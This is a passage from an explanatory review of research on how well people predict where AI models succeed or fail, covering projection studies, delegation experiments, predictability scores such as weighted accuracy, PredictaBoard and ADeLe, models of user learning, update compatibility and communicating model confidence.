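On average, participants gave away 27 of the 100 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In one gamble, they bet 32 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would bet 36, but GPT-4o bet 12. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. On a scale used by He et al., where 0 means the prediction matches the human average and 1 means it matches the model, the nine results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

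Participants also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than another participant predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also expected the chatbot to give more in a 200-token version they had never faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers.

In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other participants instead of GPT-4o's. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, and slightly more in most problems. Yet their average predictions were much more accurate, because expecting others to choose much as people usually do works well for predicting people but poorly for predicting GPT-4o.

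In a small side study, Vafa and colleagues found something similar for questions with right answers. They used only high school chemistry and logic puzzles, and told respondents that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which, so respondents had to judge both in the same way. When the answers came from a person, the more confident respondents were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. For models, the link between confidence and success was much less clear. The comparison rests on 585 judgements and the answers of 15 people, so it is suggestive at best.

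Kelly and colleagues found that workers relied less on their own performance when judging an AI than when judging a person. Workers who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their expectations of their human partner, but expected the AI to do about as well as usual. This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding, because people may well think that a machine knows more than they do and still expect it to share their preferences.

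He and colleagues also show in a theoretical model how projection can leave a user worse off when an AI improves. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the one the user would want. The default choice gives her an average loss of 1, and the burden of finding out enough to choose well would be greater than that. An AI that is off by 2.1 would give her a loss of 4.41. Because of projection, she perceives only half the gap and expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, so she sticks with the default. An improved version is off by 1.9. She now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and delegates, but her actual loss is 3.61.

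Participants who used AI tools more often did not predict GPT-4o's choices better or project their own choices onto it less. Participants reported using AI tools about two days a week on average, so this result is weak evidence about people who work with a model all day. The experiment also did not test whether people learn from seeing a model's mistakes, because participants got no feedback.

### From beliefs to choices

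Most of this evidence is about what people say they believe, and they may not act on it. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants delegate 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI. Humans did better on problems marked blue (78% against 66%), and the AI did far better on those marked green (66% against 23%). Participants saw whether each choice succeeded. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each colour, and the best choice was to give the AI only the green ones.

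Dreyfuss and Raux showed 59 participants an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and presented the AI to 58 others as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave the AI both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of the second group. In the first group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the second. Both groups had the same chance to learn the success rates, so the difference suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to assume that an AI that beats humans at hard problems also beats them at easy ones.

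They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Parents and expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. About half saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, comparable to recommending a brand of baby food in reply to that question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more natural mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. After the experiment, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used Dewey, but that is only about 15 people against 6. Raux told the podcast Colloquy that 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, so the strange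 mistakes were a poor guide to its quality.

A more recent experiment with real money found little sign that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Someone who bids 25 cents presumably thinks the chance of success is about one in two.

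The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. But when participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered their ratings more. What people say about a model may therefore not predict what they will delegate to it.

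The result doesn't refute projection, however. With a standard error of about one cent, the data are compatible with an effect of two or three cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered bids. The average also covers bids for new diagrams of every difficulty. Someone who has seen the tool fail only on complex diagrams should bid less for complex ones and more for simple ones, so two groups could make the same average bid and still give the tool different tasks. Participants also saw ten results with a clear pattern, so they had less to guess than participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's test of beliefs, who saw a single result.

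Real users usually see many answers too, but nobody marks those answers for them. Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right, while the owner has to judge for herself whether a reply to a client is good. If she accepts a bad reply, her belief in the model goes up when it should go down. Vafa and colleagues suggest that their one-answer results could be combined by Bayes' rule to predict what people believe after seeing several answers, but they haven't tested this. They also used exam questions with a single correct answer, so their results don't show how people generalize from work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

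Another limitation of the survey is that it didn't name its models, whereas people have usually heard something about a model before they try it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each person first saw a page describing either the model they were about to use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The difference shrank after they worked through three tasks but didn't disappear, and the description affected frequent chatbot users as much as others.

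The page included ability scores as well as a name, so the name alone may have a smaller effect. Morabito and colleagues also assigned everyone the same tasks, so we can't tell from the study whether a flattering description changes which tasks people give a model. But the study suggests that b(x|f) depends on a model's reputation even before people have seen it answer a question. Beliefs about an unnamed model may therefore poorly predict how h(x|f) differs between a famous model and an obscure one.

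Averages can also hide how much people's beliefs vary. In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success on average. If everyone had a deployment threshold of 90%, a person with average beliefs would do the average problem themselves rather than give it to ChatGPT. But 43% of the predictions were exactly 100%, so people acting on their own beliefs would give ChatGPT at least 43% of the problems.

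## Can a model be scored on how well people can predict it?

If people choose a model's tasks by what they believe it can do, an evaluator could score the model on how well those beliefs match its successes. Vafa and colleagues did this for eight models in 2024 and found that GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored worst for users who must avoid mistakes. The result is weak evidence for the common interpretation that stronger models fail in less predictable ways. When mistakes count heavily, a model's score can fall simply because it is right more often.

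### Weighted accuracy

Let y be 1 if the model gets a question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let b be a person's belief that it will get it right. The weighted accuracy of the belief is

y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b).

A belief of 0.8 that the model will be right scores 0.8 if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the same belief scores the remaining 0.2, multiplied by α. So α sets how much predicting a mistake counts relative to predicting a success.

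Each value of α sets a deployment threshold. Handing a question to the model counts as full trust (b = 1) and earns 1 if the model is right, while keeping it counts as no trust (b = 0) and earns α if the model would have been wrong. The threshold is α/(1 + α), as before, because earning α for avoiding a mistake affects the choice in the same way as losing α for making one. With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%.

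The highest possible score depends on α and how many mistakes the model makes. Vafa and colleagues therefore divide the average score by the average of y + α·(1 − y), the score for perfect foresight. The normalised score runs from 0 to 1, and a person who answers "50%" to everything scores exactly 0.5 for any model and any α.

They did not ask people for these beliefs. They drew 500 random pairs of questions, put both questions to each model, and had BERT, trained on their survey, simulate what a person would believe about one question after seeing how the model did on the other. Four of the eight models scored as follows, by deployment threshold:

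| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a small model that answers far fewer questions correctly, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people give them too many tasks when mistakes have serious consequences. All eight models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer ones.

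### Does the reversal hold up?

It helps to split the score into two parts. Let A be the share of questions the model gets right, B the average belief about those questions, and D the average disbelief (1 − b) about the questions it gets wrong. The normalised score is then

(A·B + α·(1 − A)·D) / (A + α·(1 − A)),

which is a weighted average of B and D. As α grows, nearly all the weight moves to D. At high thresholds the score is therefore close to the average disbelief on questions the model gets wrong, and the questions it gets right hardly count.

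D is higher when people can tell which questions a model will get wrong, which is what the score is meant to measure, but also when they are more pessimistic about every question. People see more right answers from a more accurate model, and each one tends to raise their belief in its other answers. They are correct to become more optimistic, because the model is better, but their belief also rises on the questions it will fail, which lowers D.

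An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose belief in the next answer averages 0.63 after a right answer and 0.60 after a wrong one, regardless of what the next question is. People then have no idea which questions a model will fail. Compare a weak model that gets 30% of questions right with a strong one that gets 80% right:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief, on right and wrong answers alike | 0.609 | 0.624 |
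| Score at α = 1 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Score at α = 99 | 0.392 | 0.386 |
| Score as α grows without limit | 0.391 | 0.376 |

The strong model leads at a threshold of 50% and trails at 99%, as GPT-4 did against Alpaca, and the scores are close to the published ones. Yet neither model's mistakes can be predicted. GPT-4's mistakes may have been harder to predict than Alpaca's, but a similar reversal would appear even if they weren't.

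The simulation probably exaggerated this effect, because BERT tends to overestimate how often one answer changes people's minds about a random other question.

The score also gives a model no credit for making fewer mistakes. In the example, the weak model gets 70 of every 100 questions wrong and the strong one gets 20 wrong, but dividing by the perfect-foresight total cancels the difference. Leaving out the division would be worse, because the person would then earn α for every mistake she predicts and could earn the most from the model that makes the most mistakes.

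The score also never applies the threshold it is named after. Someone who needs to be 99% sure won't hand over a question when her belief is 0.62, so she would give neither model in the example any work, and neither could harm her. The formula still counts a belief of 0.62 in a wrong answer as mostly misplaced trust. Weighted accuracy therefore can't stand in for human-deployed performance, because it measures people's beliefs and not which questions they hand over.

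Because the formula is linear in b, it also rewards overconfidence. If a model gets 80% of a group of questions right, a calibrated belief of 0.8 scores 0.68 at α = 1, while complete certainty scores 0.80. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues repeat the test with cross-entropy, which at α = 1 penalizes calibrated beliefs least. On this measure, GPT-4 ranks best of the eight models at a 95% threshold and worst at 99%. But as α grows, this measure also comes to depend only on the questions a model gets wrong, so the agreement between the two tests adds little evidence.

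Even without these objections, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models is only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and the paper gives no error bars. If GPT-4 got 100 of the 500 questions wrong and the simulated beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 0.1, its score would have a standard error of about 0.01. Every model faced the same questions, which removes some of the noise, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

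The published scores also don't fit the formula. For a fixed set of answers and beliefs, the drop in score between the 90% and 99% thresholds can be at most 2.4 times the drop between the 95% and 99% thresholds. For GPT-4 the two drops are 0.029 and 0.007, a ratio of about four, which rounding doesn't explain. Perhaps the researchers used values of α other than those implied by the stated thresholds, or a different sample of questions for each threshold. Either way, the scores at high thresholds are less reliable than reporting them to three decimal places implies.

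Misplaced trust does still occur. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about what Hume thought morality is based on, survey respondents became more confident that it could tell which of two scenarios involved a clear moral wrong, but it couldn't. The model also correctly tracked the positions of players on a football team after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical problem. Vafa and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show whether misplaced trust is more common with larger models.

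A fairer comparison would hold fixed what people have seen. The survey didn't name its models, so if two models both got the first question right, a person should have the same belief about how each will do on the second. An evaluator could restrict the comparison to such cases and measure how often people trust each model more on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong. This is the AUC again, applied to beliefs about success. It doesn't change if people's confidence rises equally on every question, and it doesn't depend on how many mistakes the model makes. To find out which model is more useful, the evaluator could also fix the share of questions people give each model, such as the half on which they trust it most, and compare success on those.

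### Do errors fall where people expect them?

People often judge what a model can do by how hard a task looks, so another approach is to check whether the model's errors fall on the tasks that look hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five sets of tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within some distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rewriting a conference schedule.

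For most of the question sets, the researchers looked for a feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They then converted that feature to the percentage of people expected to fail, which was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for a 16-letter anagram. They put each question to the models in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers in all.

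Their measure, difficulty concordance, is how closely a model's results match a step pattern, in which it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. With perfect concordance, a user would need to learn only one cut-off to avoid every mistake. A model can have perfect concordance whether it gets only the easiest tenth of the questions right or the easiest nine tenths. The measure therefore avoids the bias in weighted accuracy, but it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

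Success fell as difficulty rose in almost every case, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, but not a safe one, since no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, though it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback, got more answers right than raw models but had lower concordance. Part of the difference in concordance may come from raw models that failed nearly everything except the easiest questions, a pattern close to a single step from success to failure.

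Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, in which the model declined to answer or produced something that wasn't an answer. Raw models avoided many questions. The later models mostly gave plausible wrong answers, and they rarely avoided hard questions much more than easy ones. This makes it harder for users to learn what a model can do, because they can at least see from an avoidant answer that the task was beyond it.

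These findings seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that ChatGPT failed about a fifth of school mathematics problems whether people found them easy or hard. A difference in the range of difficulty may explain the conflict. One-digit and 100-digit additions differ in difficulty much more than two problems on the same school test do. If so, how hard a task is for humans may help people rule out extreme tasks but be of little use for choosing among the ordinary ones they consider.

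The tests left out models that use tools or work through a problem at length before answering, as current ones do. A model with a calculator can easily do 100-digit sums. Soon after publication, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples, which they describe as anecdotal, of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that these models still made mistakes on easy questions, but not how often.

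### Scoring a model together with a predictor

Difficulty is only one clue to whether a model will fail. An assessor is a program that uses any features of a question to estimate the chance that a particular model will get it right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores models and assessors in pairs. The assessor must make its estimate without seeing the model's answer, as a person does when deciding whether to hand over a task.

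Pacchiardi and colleagues use an accuracy-rejection curve. The evaluator ranks the questions by the assessor's estimate of the model's chance of success, rejects them starting with the least promising, and records the model's accuracy on those that remain. Scoring the assessor alone would give the highest score to a model that always fails, because its results are perfectly predictable.

Suppose two models each face ten questions. Model A gets seven right and model B gets six. When their assessors rank the questions from most to least promising, A's mistakes are in 3rd, 6th and 9th place, and B's are in 6th, 8th, 9th and 10th. The curves then pass through these points:

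| Questions rejected | Accuracy of A on the rest | Accuracy of B on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

A is better for someone who wants an answer to everything, but B is better for someone who can tolerate errors in at most 20% of the answers she gets. She can keep seven of B's questions and only five of A's. Pacchiardi and colleagues define the predictably valid region as the largest share of the questions that a user can keep without exceeding a given error rate. At a tolerance of 20%, it is 50% for A and 70% for B. At 30%, it is 100% for A and 80% for B.

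The curve shows coverage as well as accuracy. Unlike weighted accuracy, it also improves when a model makes fewer mistakes, since a model that makes no mistakes has 100% accuracy at every point.

Pacchiardi and colleagues drew such curves for 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. They paired each model with 12 assessors, for 492 pairs in total. Each assessor used one of four ways to turn the text of a question into numbers and one of three standard methods to learn from those numbers which questions the model gets right.

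Most of the assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor kept a fair share of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, but the share dropped sharply at 10% and was nearly zero for every pair below 5%. The order of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so no single ranking would suit all users. The leading pairs all included models from the top quarter by accuracy, which suggests that accuracy still accounts for much of the result.

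When the researchers applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard without retraining them, the results were worse and different pairs ranked highest. An assessor that has learned to predict a model's failures on one benchmark may have learned little about that model's failures on others.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the models, because the assessors were simple and better ones might find patterns that these missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this, writing that a model "is only as predictable as the quality of its assessors". A low score therefore shows only that these assessors couldn't foresee the failures.

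A high score also doesn't show that users could predict the model's success. A company can use an assessor to screen requests to its model and send the risky ones to a person, but the business owner choosing between notes and emails has only her own judgement. The same curve could be drawn using people's beliefs instead of an assessor's estimates, and it would test Vafa and colleagues' claim better than weighted accuracy does. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing assessors with people in future work. They also cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's success on a range of questions only slightly better than chance.

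### Predicting success from what a task demands

An assessor that works from the wording of questions can pick up accidental features of one benchmark, which may be why the PredictaBoard assessors transferred badly. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead describe each question by the abilities it demands, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Several of them also worked on difficulty concordance and PredictaBoard.

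ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

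GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, following a written description of each level. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, so the scales seem clear enough for a person to apply.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. One smaller version of the DeepSeek-R1 model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a much harder set, demand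 around level 4 or 5, and it got 13.3% right. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who had seen only the first score would have badly misjudged the model.

The researchers trained a separate assessor for each model to predict individual answers from the 19 demand ratings. They compared it with two assessors that worked from the text, one of which was a retrained language model, Llama 3.1 8B. On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings-based assessors and the retrained Llama both had an average AUC of 0.84. On tasks left out of the training, the ratings-based assessors scored 0.81 and Llama 0.79. On whole benchmarks left out of the training, the ratings-based assessors fell to 0.75, and the two text-based assessors fell much further.

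The estimates were also well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A prediction based only on the average benchmark score gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUC is 0.5.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This seems to be a misreading of the AUC, which the ADeLe Team give as 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama. Those figures are for new questions from familiar tasks; for new tasks, the AUCs are 0.851 and 0.843. An AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.

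The AUC may also overstate how much the ratings would help a person choose among similar tasks. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty: GPT-4o answered 98.9% of date arithmetic questions correctly but only 27.2% of those in a chemistry benchmark. An assessor can get a high AUC on such a mixture largely by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The business owner already knows that notes and emails are different kinds of work, and she wants to know which emails will go wrong. The weak results in PredictaBoard, where the questions came from a single benchmark, suggest that this is much harder to predict.

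Current models may be harder to predict than most of the 15. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that on new benchmarks the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They think this is partly due to a shortage of very hard questions, because an assessor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. The strongest models today all reason this way and are far more capable than the o1 model that topped this test. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents, and are asking other researchers to help extend it.

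Demand ratings could still help evaluators study real use, where requests rarely come with a reference answer. An evaluator with a sample from h(x|f) could rate the requests, apply the model's assessor and estimate the model's human-deployed performance without grading any responses. Real requests differ from benchmark questions at least as much as one benchmark differs from another, so the 0.75 for new benchmarks is probably the most to expect. *Scales++*, a 2025 paper on choosing test questions, uses the ratings more modestly, to pick small subsets of benchmarks that cost less to run.

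The ratings might not make a model more predictable to its users. Its failures could follow its ability profile closely and still surprise people who have never seen the profile or can't tell what level of reasoning their request demands. Nineteen numbers per task are too many to keep in mind, though in the 2025 preprint, six of them predicted success almost as well. Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can apply the scales, but not whether people who know a model's profile choose better tasks for it.

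## Do people learn where a model works, and what helps them?

The business owner has to judge her model by the answers it has given her, because she has no ability profile of it. After a few months she may know that it writes good meeting notes, and perhaps which kinds of email it gets wrong. Gans uses an economic model to work out how much this knowledge is worth and how long it might take to gain.

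### Gaps on a line

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number. The difference between any two answers is random, with a variance equal to the distance between the tasks, so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI has the exact answer at points scattered randomly along the line, an average of L per unit of length. Between two known points, it estimates answers by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other.

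Take a gap of length X between two known points, and a task at distance s from one end. The expected squared error of the AI's answer is

s · (X − s) / X.

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and rises to X/4 in the middle. Over the whole gap, s averages X/2 and s² averages X²/3, so the average error is X/2 − X/3 = X/6.

The average gap is 1/L long. A task's chance of falling in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, X, because longer gaps take up more of the line. The average length of the gap around a task is therefore the mean of X² divided by the mean of X. For points scattered at random, the mean of X² is 2/L², so this average is 2/L. A user who can't see the gaps faces an average error of 1/(3L), twice the 1/(6L) that would result if every gap counted equally.

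Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Each user has a tolerance for error, which we can call T. A task she does herself is worth 0, and a task she hands over is worth 1 − error/T. T is small when mistakes are expensive or hard to check. If she can't tell one task from another, she has to hand over everything or nothing, and handing over everything pays only if

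T ≥ 1/(3L).

Someone who trusted the equal-weight average would adopt the AI if her tolerance were above 1/(6L), and would be worse off for doing so if her tolerance were between the two figures.

Suppose that T is 1 on the bridge, so that the user breaks even if the spans under her feet average 6 metres. The 5-metre average suggests that she should cross, and the 6.8-metre average shows that she shouldn't. She can still gain from the bridge if she can see where the long spans are:

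| What she can see | Share of tasks she hands over | Average error on those tasks | Value per task, counting all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she hands over everything | 100% | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| Which span each task is on | 20% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The exact error on each task | 43% | 0.44 | 0.24 |

In the last row she also uses the first 1.17 metres at each end of the long spans, where the error is still below 1. The bridge is the same in all three rows, so the value comes entirely from choosing which parts to use. The same happens when points are scattered at random. A user whose tolerance is exactly 1/(3L) gains nothing from blind use, but if she could see the error on each task, she would hand over about three fifths of her tasks and gain about a third of what a perfect AI would give her.

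### Does the benchmark really mislead by a factor of two?

Gans argues that many benchmarks resemble the equal-weight average because they count each subject once, however many requests it accounts for. The factor of two depends on this weighting. Gans acknowledges that if a benchmark samples tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them, long gaps get their full weight and the difference disappears. The difference also depends on how unevenly the known points are spaced. The ratio between the two averages is 1 plus the square of (standard deviation of gap lengths ÷ mean gap length), which is 2 for random scatter, 1.36 for the bridge and 1 for equal spacing.

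A more doubtful assumption is that the model does worst in the areas that supply the most tasks. This is true on the line because tasks arrive evenly along it, so a longer gap supplies more tasks and is also covered worse. But companies have good reason to train their models on what people ask most often. If a model gets 95% right in a subject that supplies 80% of requests and 60% right in one that supplies the rest, weighting the subjects equally gives 77.5%, but users see 88%. A benchmark that weights subjects equally can therefore underestimate the accuracy users see as well as overestimate it.

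An evaluator can correct for this ordinary distribution shift by reweighting, but the correction is harder once users can see the gaps. An equal-weight benchmark would report an average error of 0.83 on the bridge. With the same model, the average error would be 1.13 for a user who doesn't know which spans are short and 0.33 for one who does. Gans therefore recommends that an evaluation report the value users get after withholding the tasks the model does badly, and the share of tasks they give it.

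### Why learning can be slow

Real users have to find the gaps by checking answers. In Gans's account of learning, the user checks one task at a time, gets a noisy reading of the model's error on it, and assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. She always checks next the task whose error she is least certain about. After n checks, her largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/n, where γ is the most she could learn from n checks about the errors across all tasks.

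γ grows faster when tasks differ in more ways and when errors change sharply between neighbouring tasks. For one standard description of a rough map (a Matérn kernel with smoothness ½), and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect and 64 times as many if they differ in five. This would explain why people might quickly master a narrow routine, such as summarising meetings from a fixed template, and never master open-ended requests.

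The result, which Gans calls "a speed limit on mastery", is an upper bound on uncertainty, so it sets a minimum speed for learning, not a maximum. A careful user learns at least this fast and may learn much faster.

A better reason to expect slow learning is that people get feedback only on the tasks they hand over. If the owner stopped handing over emails after two bad replies, she will never see that the next version writes them well. Gans proves that an improvement outside the area a user has explored doesn't change her choices until she tries something there. The proof assumes that updates never make any task worse and that experience with one task gives no information about sufficiently different ones. But people also hear about improvements from colleagues and advertisements. And the trivia players in Kelly and colleagues' experiment expected an AI's abilities to be correlated across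 unrelated topics, so real users may generalize too widely rather than too narrowly. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means h(x|f) can depend on what earlier models got wrong.

### Do experienced users do better?

Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and the longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The summary's figure of "10% higher" is presumably relative.

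Users who had signed up earlier were also 7 points more likely to use Claude for their jobs. For each additional year since sign-up, a user's requests took almost one more year of schooling to understand. The tasks whose users were most experienced included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those whose users were newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores. Longer-term users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction.

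To separate skill from choice of task, Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of request, such as corporate financial analysis. The difference in success fell from 5 points to about 3, or about 4 after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country. These controls suit the question of whether experienced users get more out of the same task. They are less suited to testing whether people learn where a model works, because someone who has learned this brings different tasks, and the controls remove that difference. Taken at face value, about 2 of the 5 points are associated with the kinds of task people bring and about 3 with something else, such as how they ask.

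Even the 3 points may not come from learning, because people who get poor results tend to leave. Suppose that half of new users have requests on which Claude succeeds 80% of the time, and half have requests of the same general kind on which it succeeds 60% of the time. New users then average 70% success. If half of the second group quits within six months, the remaining users average 73%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic names this possibility, along with the chance that early adopters were more technical from the start. Following the same people from their first week would help settle this, if the analysis included those who quit.

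Users' choice of model gives some evidence that they match models to tasks. Paying users of the Claude website chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share of their conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do the task. Among customers whose own software sends requests to Claude, it rose by 2.8 points. But users could choose this way without having learned where the cheaper models fail. They may simply believe Anthropic's description of Opus, or save it for important work because it uses up their allowance faster.

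### Updates that break what people have learned

Gans assumes that updates never make a task worse. This is the same condition as dominance, and real updates seldom meet it. Bansal and colleagues illustrated the danger in 2019 with a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it on them. In the Marvin game, players whose AI changed in this way earned less than players whose AI never improved.

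Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old system's correct cases that the new one also gets right. They also define a narrower condition, local compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusted the old system. Local compatibility is closer to what matters in use. In the earlier example of an update that improves the owner's emails but spoils some of her notes, the old model got 50 notes right, and the new one gets 35 of those right. If it also gets right all 25 emails that the old one did, its overall score is 80%, but its score on the notes, the only work she had been handing over, is 70%.

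Developers can raise the compatibility score during training. Bansal and colleagues add a weighted penalty for errors on examples that the old system got right. On three datasets, about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, a moderate weight made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only a little, while a large weight reduced it more. The results show that low compatibility comes partly from what developers train for, since ordinary training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not users already rely on it. The tests used small classifiers, so they don't show how much accuracy a language model would lose.

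### Showing people how confident a model is

Users would have less to learn if the model warned them about its weak answers. The probability a model assigns to its chosen answer can be used for such warnings, but ordinary users never see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation.

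In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

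Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This overestimate may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high. The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, and any participants used to better answers had no feedback to correct their expectations. The even spread may also have made the models' confidence look more informative than it would be on typical questions.

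In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. People believed the confident explanations more, and the longer ones too, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's hidden confidence, to simulate an assistant that expresses its doubts honestly. With these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at picking out wrong answers.

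However, matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, which they had to answer after seeing the model's answer. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning helps only someone who has a better alternative. The owner has one because she can write her own emails, so in Gans's terms she can step off the bridge.

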